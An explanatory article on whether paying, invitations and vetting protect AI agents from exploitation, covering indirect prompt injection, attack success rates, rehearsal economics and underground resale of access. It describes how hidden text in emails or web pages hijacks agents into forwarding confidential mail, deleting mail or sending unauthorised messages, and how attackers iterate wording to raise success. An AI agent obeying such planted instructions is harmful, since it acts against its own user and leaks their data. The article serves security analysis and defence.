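# Open and Closed AI Agents: Do Paywalls and Restricted Access Reduce Exploitation?

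## How AI agents are attacked and what "open" and "closed" mean

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user. A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and on its own it only produces text. To answer mail, book a table or repair a website, it needs software that turns its output into clicks, messages and commands, and permission to use the user's accounts. An agent product is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act for the user.

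Developers have released such products on very different terms. Some are free to all, while others have cost from $20 to $500 a month, started by invitation, or gone only to organisations that the developer had vetted. Developers often restrict access partly for safety. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began a pilot of an extension that lets Claude act inside the user's own Chrome browser. The company limited the pilot to 1,000 paying subscribers because it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Such limits help against attackers who have to sign up first, but many do not have to, because of the way an agent takes in text.

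### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers on large language models (LLMs) that act as agents and describes the loop that a typical agent runs. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up background documents and reason out a plan. The model then writes a "tool call", a short command such as one to open an email. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the result, in this case the body of the email, to the model's existing input. The loop then repeats.

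The model's context is the running text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any other material the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger. Only the instructions and the request deserve trust. Separators mark where each piece begins and ends, but the model processes everything as a single sequence, so a stranger's text can imitate the developer's or the user's.

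Older technologies had the same weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that a new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Websites had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this attack completely by marking input as data, which the database software will never execute.

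In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks gives false comfort, because a language model does not separate "instructions" from "data" and only predicts the next piece of text. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf. He advises limiting what the model can do, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be fooled.

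Developers partly defend against these attacks by training models to give the owner's instructions more weight and by tagging outside text so that the model can tell it apart. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that such methods reduce the risk but don't eliminate it as long as trusted and untrusted text share a context. Companies that sell agents largely agree. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI predicts that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in its own browser agent.

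### An assistant sorting email

In November 2025, Anthropic explained the attack using the example of a user who asks an agent to go through recent mail and draft replies to meeting requests. One message looks like an enquiry from a supplier but also contains white text on a white background. The user cannot see this text, but the agent's software passes it to the model with the rest of the message. The hidden text instructs the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies.

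If the attack works, the model treats that passage as part of its task and writes a tool call to forward the confidential messages. The software checks whether the agent is allowed to send mail. The user gave the agent that permission so it could send replies, so the software forwards the messages. The agent then drafts the replies, and the user comes back to find the work done.

The attacker in this story needed only an email address. They did not steal a password, break into a server, or have an account with the agent's developer, and they may not have known which agent the victim used.

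Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a page, email or file that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to it: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction into the product. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form against working applications in 2023. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues classified, 20 concern the indirect form.

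Developers have produced the email attack in their own tests. In one Anthropic test, an email disguised as a request from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's mail without asking for confirmation. Defences added later stopped that message. OpenAI found an attack that made its agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. Both companies staged these attacks themselves, so the results show that such attacks can happen but not how often they do.

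The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can reach. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, traces how data moves through several browser agents. It reports that an attacker who can only add text to the conversation can make the agent give a false answer. The attacker can also steal data if the agent can fetch private data from sites where the user is logged in and send requests to outside servers, and many useful agents are designed to do both.

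Browser agents can also weaken the "same-origin policy", the rule in ordinary browsers that stops a malicious website in one tab from reading a bank's page in another. An agent that can see both pages may carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that, for such agents, this protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions.

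### Attack success rate

The usual measure of that resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants under stated test conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks the model actually encountered. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. By August 2026, Anthropic had a harder test, made of attacks collected from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to improve them. On that test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with the strongest safeguards from November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Newer models did far better on the harder test. With all current safeguards on, no attack succeeded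 against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

A low attack success rate can still leave a user exposed to an attacker who tries many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that ignored a message yesterday will probably ignore a copy of it today. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who repeats the same message, and is more accurate for one who keeps changing the approach.

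### Four meanings of "open"

The terms "open" and "closed" cover at least four separate properties of an agent, and each affects attacks differently.

A paywall closes a product in the sense that it limits who may use it. An access restriction is any such limit, such as a price, a waiting list, an invitation, a regional limit, an identity check or vetting. It determines who can try out attacks on the product and which users are exposed to them.

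An open-source agent is one whose code anyone may read, run and change, regardless of which model it calls. Both defenders and attackers can look for mistakes in the software around the model.

The model itself is open-weight if its trained parameters can be downloaded. An attacker can then calculate which wording shifts its output most instead of guessing. This helps, but attackers often don't need it. Only 9 of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues assume access to a model's parameters.

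The last sense of "open" and "closed" concerns who learns about flaws. Trail of Bits offered coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, to the makers of the browsers it had broken. The makers declined, and the firm published without naming any product, so users could not tell from the article whether their browser was affected.

Six products show how loosely the four are related. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Public databases such as GCVE list its flaws, and one 2026 entry gives the affected versions, the developers' advisory and the exact change that fixed the fault. Comet is a browser from the search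 company Perplexity. PPC Land reports that it moved from a $200 plan to free release, and Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reports a partial reversal. According to CNA's report on a lawsuit, *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, Perplexity layers its own extensions on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so Comet's code is a mix of open and closed.

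Devin is a programming agent made by Cognition, whose *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) lists its changed prices. The tracking site Amplifying (2026) lists no public code for it. Manus is a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up. The Standard's *Chinese AI agent Manus opens registration for free* reports that Manus ended its invitation system, and Al Bawaba's *New Chinese Manus AI agent now free to register* (2025) dates the change. Claude in Chrome is a browser agent that was first released to 1,000 subscribers and later opened to every paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Claude Mythos Preview is strictly a model, which users build into their own agents. Anthropic gave it to a group of large companies and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more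 partners* reports a later round of invitations.

| Product | Who may use it | Who may read the code | Who may download the model | Who hears of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Anyone, since November 2025 | Anyone (GitHub, August 2026) | Depends on the model the user connects | Everyone, through public advisories (GCVE, 2026) |
| Comet | $200-a-month subscribers and some of the waiting list from July 2025; anyone from October 2025 (PPC Land); browser control behind credits since September 2026 (Cubbins) | Chromium base open, Perplexity's additions closed (CNA, November 2026) | No download; hosted | Perplexity decides |
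| Devin | $500-a-month Team plan or pay-as-you-go until April 2026; free plan since (Cognition) | Closed (Amplifying, June 2026) | No download; hosted | Cognition decides |
| Manus | By invitation from March 2025 (The Standard); anyone since May 2025 (Al Bawaba) | Closed | No download; hosted | The company decides |
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 subscribers from August 2025; all paid plans since December 2025 (Anthropic) | Closed | No download; hosted | Anthropic decides |
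| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 vetted organisations from April 2026; some 150 more from June (Engadget) | Closed | No download; hosted | Anthropic decides |

Almost all the changes are in the column for use. When Comet went from $200 a month to free, Perplexity did not publish its extensions or take on any new duty to disclose flaws. Comparing "closed Comet" with "open Comet" therefore compares two prices and cannot show whether open source is safer. OpenClaw is the most open of these agents, but a user may connect it to a model that nobody outside the model's developer can inspect.

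### Hijacking and misuse

"Exploitation" also covers two different things. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of someone else's agent, as in the email example. In misuse, a person uses their own agent against others, for instance by having it search a company's network for a way in.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview over concerns about misuse. The company said that AI models could now outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Vetting customers makes obvious sense when the customer is the potential attacker, but a hijacker is usually not a customer. He needs the victim to have access to the agent, and his own access may matter little. Hijacking is therefore the main case to consider in judging whether paywalls reduce exploitation, and the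 harder one.

Attackers can also use AI models to find ways to exploit AI agents. OpenAI trained a language model to find planted messages that would fool OpenAI's own browser agent, and the model found strategies that the company's human testers had not. An outsider with a capable enough model could try the same on other people's agents, but without OpenAI's private access to the target's reasoning.

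### What a restriction can change

The number of successful hijackings over some period is roughly the number of planted messages that agents read, multiplied by the attack success rate. An access restriction can affect this number in three ways, not all in the same direction.

Restricting access to an agent can reduce the number of attackers. Someone who cannot use the agent cannot practice attacking it, and may give up or send clumsier messages. Restricting access does not make those messages any harder to send.

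Restricting access can reduce the number of victims even when each user faces a higher risk. In a hypothetical example, every user's agent reads one planted message a month. A closed pilot (a release to a small chosen group before a wider one) with 1,000 users and an attack success rate of 10% would have 100 hijackings a month, while a public release with a million users and a 1% rate would have 10,000. The pilot has a hundredth as many hijackings, but each of its users faces ten times the risk. When a developer reports few incidents during a closed pilot, the low count may mostly reflect the small number of users. A fair comparison of restricted and unrestricted agents needs the rate of hijackings per user or, better still, per planted message read.

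Restricting access can also reduce the number of helpful testers, which raises the success rate of attacks over time because flaws that nobody reports tend to stay. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browser agents, including Claude's, in January and February 2026. By then any paying subscriber could install Claude's agent, but the previous September the researchers would have needed a place in the pilot. A restriction may therefore protect people at first by keeping them away from a weak product, but harm them later if the product reaches them with flaws that outsiders would have caught.

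## What an attacker needs an account for, and when the price matters

To hijack someone else's agent, an attacker has to learn how the agent behaves, write the hidden text, test and refine it, plant it where the victim's agent will read it, and collect the gain. A price or a waiting list hinders only some of these steps.

### The steps that need an account

Planted text works better when it fits the agent, so an attacker starts by studying the agent. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tricked Claude in Chrome and several programming agents with text that imitated trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, instead of giving instructions. The attack requires knowing the format in which the agent passes data to its model, which they assume a real attacker could learn in one of several ways. An obvious way is to use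 the product. For an open-source agent, reading the code may be enough.

An attacker can write malicious text without access to an agent, but needs access to test it, because testing means putting the text in front of a running agent, watching what happens and changing the wording. For a hosted agent, that requires an account. Where anyone can get one, attackers can practise on their own material first, as Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) observed of a coding assistant in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*.

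An attacker doesn't need an account to plant the text, as in the earlier example of the supplier's email. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes scam pages filled with search terms to attract agents looking for a programming library. The attacker doesn't need an account to collect the money or data either, since the victim's agent sends it to an address the attacker controls.

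A paywall therefore makes attackers pay to rehearse an attack but not to deliver it. How well it protects people depends on how much less effective an attack is without rehearsal, and on whether the attacker expects to earn more than the fee.

### What rehearsal is worth

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected hidden instructions from live websites that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. When they replayed these unchanged against test agents, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. They then used a program that ran the target agent on the page, identified why the attack had failed, rewrote the text and tried again, up to 64 times for each attack. Success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%, averaging 78.79%.

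The gap is large, though those higher rates probably overstate a little how often an attacker would succeed. The program stopped as soon as one version worked on one page with one task, while a real victim's agent will be doing something slightly different when it reads the text.

Rehearsal can also be short. *IterInject* (2026) reports a similar experiment on four models, with 248 cases for each. Of the 635 successful attacks, 616 needed revision, but the first success came on average at the third try, counting the original wording as the first. The hardest model to attack took about six tries. An attacker who needs so few tries can finish within one month's subscription.

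Repeated attempts help an attacker more against some agents than others. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within fifteen would have been about 38%, so repetition helped less than the single-attempt rate suggests. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, which is lower than the rate for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol.

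The attempts cost money too. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose preparation cost about $20 in model fees, plus a subscription to Anthropic's programming agent that covered roughly another $115 of use. Methods that train an attacking model by trial and error may need 10,000 queries, which can cost more than $100 against an expensive target. These sums are similar to the subscription prices of the agents under attack.

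Some attacks work without first being tested on the victim's product. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied agents that trade shares based on the news, with an attacker who could only post in public. The attacker plants false evidence rather than instructions, so this is not quite indirect prompt injection. Invented news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two templates of about 30 words worked on all 15 stocks tested. A paywall around the trading agent would not have stopped these attacks, but an attacker would still have to find out somewhere which templates work, because others in the set failed.

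So far, most people who plant text for AI agents seem not to test it first, so a fee for access makes no difference to them. Google's researchers searched an archive of the public web for known attacks on AI systems and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. SecurityWeek adds that the researchers saw no sign of attackers using the published research at scale, though malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

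### A break-even sum

A simple model shows when an attacker who does want to rehearse will pay for access. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published estimate. An attack pays when

N × e × s × v > F + C

N is the number of users, e is the chance that a given user's agent encounters the planted text, and s is the attack success rate. The attacker gains v from each success. F is the price of access, and C is all other costs.

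Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who want money must on average gain more than they spend, counting both failed and successful attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use nearly the same calculation for software flaws. They multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

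Suppose one user in a thousand encounters the text, each success earns the attacker $500, and there are no other costs. If the success rate s is 11.2%, the rate Anthropic reported for its browser agent when the 2025 pilot began, each user is worth 5.6 cents to the attacker.

With 1,000 users the expected gain is $56, so an attacker who pays a $200 fee loses money on average, but with a million users the expected gain is $56,000 and the fee is negligible. The attack breaks even at about 3,570 users if access costs $200 and at 357 if it costs $20.

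In this example, a small user base protects people far more than the fee does. Shrinking the product from a million users to a thousand leaves the attacker nearly $56,000 worse off, while raising the price from $20 to $200 leaves the attacker only $180 worse off. To deter the same attacker by price alone, a developer with a million users would have to charge about $56,000.

A high price reduces hijackings in two ways, by deterring attackers and by keeping customers away. If the fee persuades an attacker to give up, every user is safer. Shrinking the user base from a million to a thousand cuts the expected hijackings from 112 to about 0.1, but leaves each remaining user's risk, e × s, unchanged. When Perplexity dropped the $200 price of its Comet browser, attackers could rehearse for less money and had more people to target, so comparing hijacking counts from before and after could not separate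 the two effects.

The model leaves out the option of planting the text untested, without paying the fee. The fee only buys a better success rate. The highest rate that Chen and colleagues found before revision was 4.00%, and the lowest after it was 30.66%. At those rates, with the same e and v, rehearsal adds about 13 cents per user, so it is worth a $200 fee from about 1,500 users upwards. Below that number, a sensible attacker posts the untested version, which costs next to nothing, so the fee makes the attack less effective but doesn't prevent it.

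Setting C to zero also favours the attacker. If automated testing costs $100, the break-even point for a $20 product rises from 357 users to about 2,140. The attacker's time is also a cost, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) includes a model of phishing that prices it at an hourly wage. At $20 an hour, ten hours of work cost as much as the $200 fee.

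AI is lowering these other costs, which weakens the protection a product gets from having few users. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who spends even $1,000 up front needs at least several thousand possible victims to expect any profit. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The search cost $270 and found 19 real flaws, three of them serious, although people had to check the model's 54 reports by hand. The researchers judged in 2025 that this was still too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals, but expected cheaper models to change that.

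### What one hijacking brings in

The $500 in the example is a guess, and most of the evidence for checking it comes from older kinds of fraud. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives figures from consumer reports to the US Federal Trade Commission. The median loss was $415 when the criminal made contact by email, $1,000 by text message and $1,835 by phone. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who complained of an imposter scam had lost no money, and that the median loss among the rest was $700.

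Criminals also keep less than their victims lose. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the money and sends it on irreversibly. A thief can use each mule for one or two transfers. Control of ordinary computers sold for only about $100 to $180 per thousand machines.

The amounts at stake in attacks on AI agents vary widely. Zscaler found scam pages that charged $3.00 for a fake software licence. In the company's test, which set no spending limit, 4 of 26 models paid. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, but does not show that any agent obeyed it. Wang and Saxena put the profit from misleading one trading agent at about $10, and the cost of the post used to mislead it at less than a cent.

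The table shows how far the break-even point moves with v, keeping e at 0.001, s at 11.2% and C at zero.

| Gain per success | Where the figure comes from | Users needed at $20 | Users needed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | Bulk price of one hijacked computer (Herley) | 1.2 million | 11.9 million |
| $3 | Fake software licence (Zscaler) | 59,500 | 595,000 |
| $10 | Misled trading agent (Wang and Saxena) | 17,900 | 179,000 |
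| $415 | Median loss to email fraud (Experian) | 430 | 4,300 |
| $500 | The worked example | 357 | 3,570 |
| $5,000 | PayPal request, not known to have succeeded (Sewani) | 36 | 357 |

A $200 fee could deter attackers from rehearsing against a product with several hundred thousand users if a typical success is worth only a few dollars. If a success is worth thousands of dollars, the fee stops mattering by the time the product has a few hundred users.

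The chance e that an agent encounters the text is just as uncertain. Chen and colleagues identified about 58,000 distinct pages with working hidden instructions among the pages one company's browser agent read over roughly a year. Agents do encounter such text, but calculating the risk per user would also require the number of users and how much each browsed. Attackers can raise e themselves, as the scammers tried to do with their search terms.

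The attack success rate has changed most since the 2025 pilot. At the 0.3% that Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, the attacker in the worked example would need about 133,000 users to cover a $200 fee. The drop in the success rate raises the break-even point 37-fold, while raising the price from $20 to $200 raises it tenfold. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so the attacker's expected gain may be small but not zero.

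### When one victim is enough

All these calculations are for an attacker who posts something and waits. A targeted attacker picks a victim and writes to them, so N is 1 and e is close to 1. The attack is profitable when s × v is greater than F + C. With a success rate of 11.2% and no other costs, a $200 fee is worth paying for a victim who would yield more than about $1,790, and a $20 fee for one who would yield more than $179. An agent with access to a company's payments could easily yield that much.

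Fraud losses suggest there are such victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports losses of $21 billion in 2025 and just over a million complaints to the FBI. The average is around $20,000 per complaint, many times the medians the Federal Trade Commission found. The two agencies count different things, but a gap this large probably means a minority of victims lose most of the money.

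A small user base doesn't protect someone the attacker has already chosen. Restricting access may even leave a user base made up of the best targets, such as people who can spend $200 a month on a browser, or the companies and maintainers of critical software who were given access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The attacker still has to find victims worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeted attacks need value that is visible and concentrated in a few victims. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attack in 20 has to succeed to cover costs, the attacker needs a clue that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. A developer that keeps its customer list private helps keep such clues scarce, because the attacker may not know whether a given finance director uses the agent that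 the attack was made for. A public list of partners reveals who uses the agent, and so does a participant who posts about being in the pilot.

Language models may also make targeting cheaper. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the emails of employees at Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and without any help it found that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Criminals have usually had to choose between reaching many people and studying a few closely. A model that can read each victim's mail removes much of the need to choose, and it raises v by finding what each person would pay most to keep secret.

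Attackers who are not after money do not weigh the price of an account against expected profit. Even $500 a month is a trivial expense for a government that wants a rival's documents.

### The researcher's side of the sum

An honest researcher also has to weigh the price of access against the expected gain, which is the chance of finding a flaw that the developer accepts, multiplied by the bounty or the benefit to the researcher's reputation. The number of users does not directly affect this gain, because a developer pays for a flaw only once, whereas a criminal profits from every victim. The researcher also needs the account for nearly the whole job, because it would be wrong to try the attack on strangers, so researchers have to act as their own victims.

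A researcher with a one-in-ten chance of earning a $500 bounty, close to the average that Carlini and colleagues cite for one common type of website flaw, expects $50. That justifies a $20 subscription but not a $200 one, which would require a 40% chance. The attacker in the worked example expects $56 from a product with 1,000 users, so a $200 fee deters both. With a million users, it deters only the researcher. On these assumptions, the attacker expects to gain more than the researcher once the product has more than about 900 users, and a rising price then deters the researcher first.

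Real researchers vary more than this. For a salaried team, $200 is small beside a week's wages, and a well-known finding can be worth more than the bounty. The fee mainly discourages students and hobbyists. Popular products also tend to offer better rewards. Carlini and colleagues put bounties for serious flaws in large projects at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would make any of these subscription fees negligible. Small projects rarely have even a dedicated contact for security reports, and when Carlini's team wrote to the developers of the flawed browser extensions, only one replied.

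A developer can make research more profitable by raising bounties or giving researchers free accounts, without increasing what an attacker can earn from users. An invitation-only product is harder on researchers than an expensive one because nobody can buy access. Researchers who follow the rules have to wait for an invitation, while an attacker may be willing to use someone else's account.

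## How well paywalls, invitations and vetting keep people out

Someone who cannot or will not sign up for an AI product can often use it through another person's account, or through one that a dealer opened under a false name. Dealers sell both kinds of account, usually for much less than the official price.

### Paid accounts

A thief who copies a session token to another computer may be able to enter the owner's account without a password or a second code. The token is a piece of data that a website leaves in the browser at login so that it can recognise the user on later visits. An API key does a similar job for software. It is a long secret string that lets a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense. Infostealers, malicious programs hidden in downloads such as doctored video games, collect both tokens and keys.

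Criminals sell data stolen from infected machines in bulk and give some of it away to attract customers. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by Okta, which sells login software, examines one free batch, released on Telegram in August 2026, with data from 5,871 machines. Okta found session tokens for Anthropic accounts on 404 of them, or about 7%. Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not expired. The batch also held 24 working API keys for four AI services. Okta found many more tokens for Google and Microsoft accounts, but these are weaker evidence of a trade in AI access because they open a person's whole account, whether or not the person uses its AI features.

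A stolen token may fail even before it expires. The victim's employer may have spotted the theft and logged everyone out, or the account may accept connections only from the company's own network. A newer technique ties each token to one device, so a copy is useless elsewhere, but every website has to adopt it separately. Even so, an attacker who wants to practise on a $200 agent needs only one working token to use the same product as the paying customer, who is billed for the attacker's use. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that one software architect was charged $25,000 for use he had not authorised, and adds that stolen accounts make it harder to trace an attack to the person behind it.

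Other dealers resell access without stealing from users. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service that collects cloud accounts with free credit for new customers, then sells access to Claude through them at 5% to 15% of the official price. The operators accidentally exposed their customer count, which showed 872 active users. A second service, which said it used credit meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000.

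The Chinese market for resold access is far bigger. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described in 2026 how resellers there pass a customer's requests to Anthropic through accounts abroad and send back the answers. They usually charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. They keep prices down by pooling free credit, buying other people's unused allowances, or splitting one $200 subscription among several customers. Some also use accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many.

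At a tenth of the official price, a $200 fee becomes $20, and the attacker in the earlier worked example needs only a tenth as many users to break even. This assumes the cheaper access is good enough for practising the attack, which depends on the agent. A programming agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer and works much the same through a reseller's connection as through Anthropic's. A browser agent also relies on its developer's extension, instructions and filters. An attacker who practises on the model alone leaves these out and will probably overestimate how well the attack works on the real product.

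Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which found that many had substituted another model for the one buyers paid for. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's official service. The reseller can also read everything that passes through, including a criminal's rehearsal of an attack. Several Chinese developers said some resellers make their real profit by selling these records, but Qian could not verify this.

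Most customers have no such plans. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them, and WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Claude is especially popular with Chinese programmers, who prefer it to local models for writing code. Criminals also buy access. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found dealers on criminal forums offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, while other members asked for help with basic setup. The size of the resale market is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers use it, but it does mean that an attacker put off by the official price can easily find a lower one.

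### Regional rules and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of evading these rules to train their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax.

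The developers bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic made these attributions itself and uses them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, so it has an interest in the campaigns looking serious. But if its count of accounts is even roughly right, an organised buyer can get as many accounts as it needs.

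The accounts did leave traces. Some shared payment methods or sent requests at coordinated times, and request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. The campaigns differed from normal use in their volume and repetition, with tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities.

Someone rehearsing a hijacking would be much harder to spot this way. *IterInject* found that rehearsal can take only a few attempts, and these would look like a normal customer's requests. A developer could instead look for accounts whose agents repeatedly encounter planted instructions, since few ordinary users' agents would. But an honest researcher's account would show the same pattern, so the developer would need some way to tell researchers from attackers.

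Anthropic responded to the campaigns partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Students and independent researchers depend on the same routes for cheap access.

In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes suppliers who get past these checks with forged documents and AI-generated faces, or by recruiting people in poorer countries to take the check in person. Her account of the recruiting comes from informal conversations and desk research. It has a documented precedent in Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes. Dealers sold iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Qian says she can still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

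If the checks had made accounts scarce, resale prices should have risen. Qian found Claude on sale at about 10% of the official price after the checks began, and Okta found similar discounts that summer. The services that Okta studied advertised credit from Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which also sell access to Claude. Their accounts may never have faced Anthropic's identity check, so the low prices don't prove that the check is easy to beat, but they suggest that a developer who sells through several channels has to guard all of them.

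Okta recommends that AI companies require anyone opening an account to use a passkey, a login credential held on the user's device. It has not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, but Okta sells passkey software, and fraudsters may prefer services that don't require passkeys. A hijacker needs only one account, and Okta concedes that a passkey will not stop a determined person from opening one.

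### Invitations

Invitations are harder to collect in bulk, because the developer decides how many to issue. While Manus was invitation-only in the spring of 2025, resellers asked as much as 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) for a code, according to Qi. That is an asking price, not a confirmed sale, and a few extravagant listings could account for it.

If codes had cost that much, the attacker in the worked example would have needed about 250,000 users to break even. Scarcity may therefore have briefly deterred this kind of attacker better than any of the subscription fees. But it didn't limit what people could do once they had access, and one beta user extracted the files that Manus ran on.

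Manus dropped its invitation requirement after about two months and gave early users 1,000 free credits plus 300 more each day. In earlier tests, processing an article of several thousand Chinese characters had used about 200 credits, so a patient attacker could practise a little every day for free.

### The vetted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted partners to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized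 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The group reportedly got in with the help of someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and guessed where the model was hosted from how Anthropic had named its other models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used information from a data leak at another company, and used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

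Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own core systems. VKTR reported at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed how the outsiders got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities. Coverage around the world, including Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), repeated Bloomberg's findings, so the date of entry, the contractor's role and the claim that the outsiders used the model harmlessly all rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

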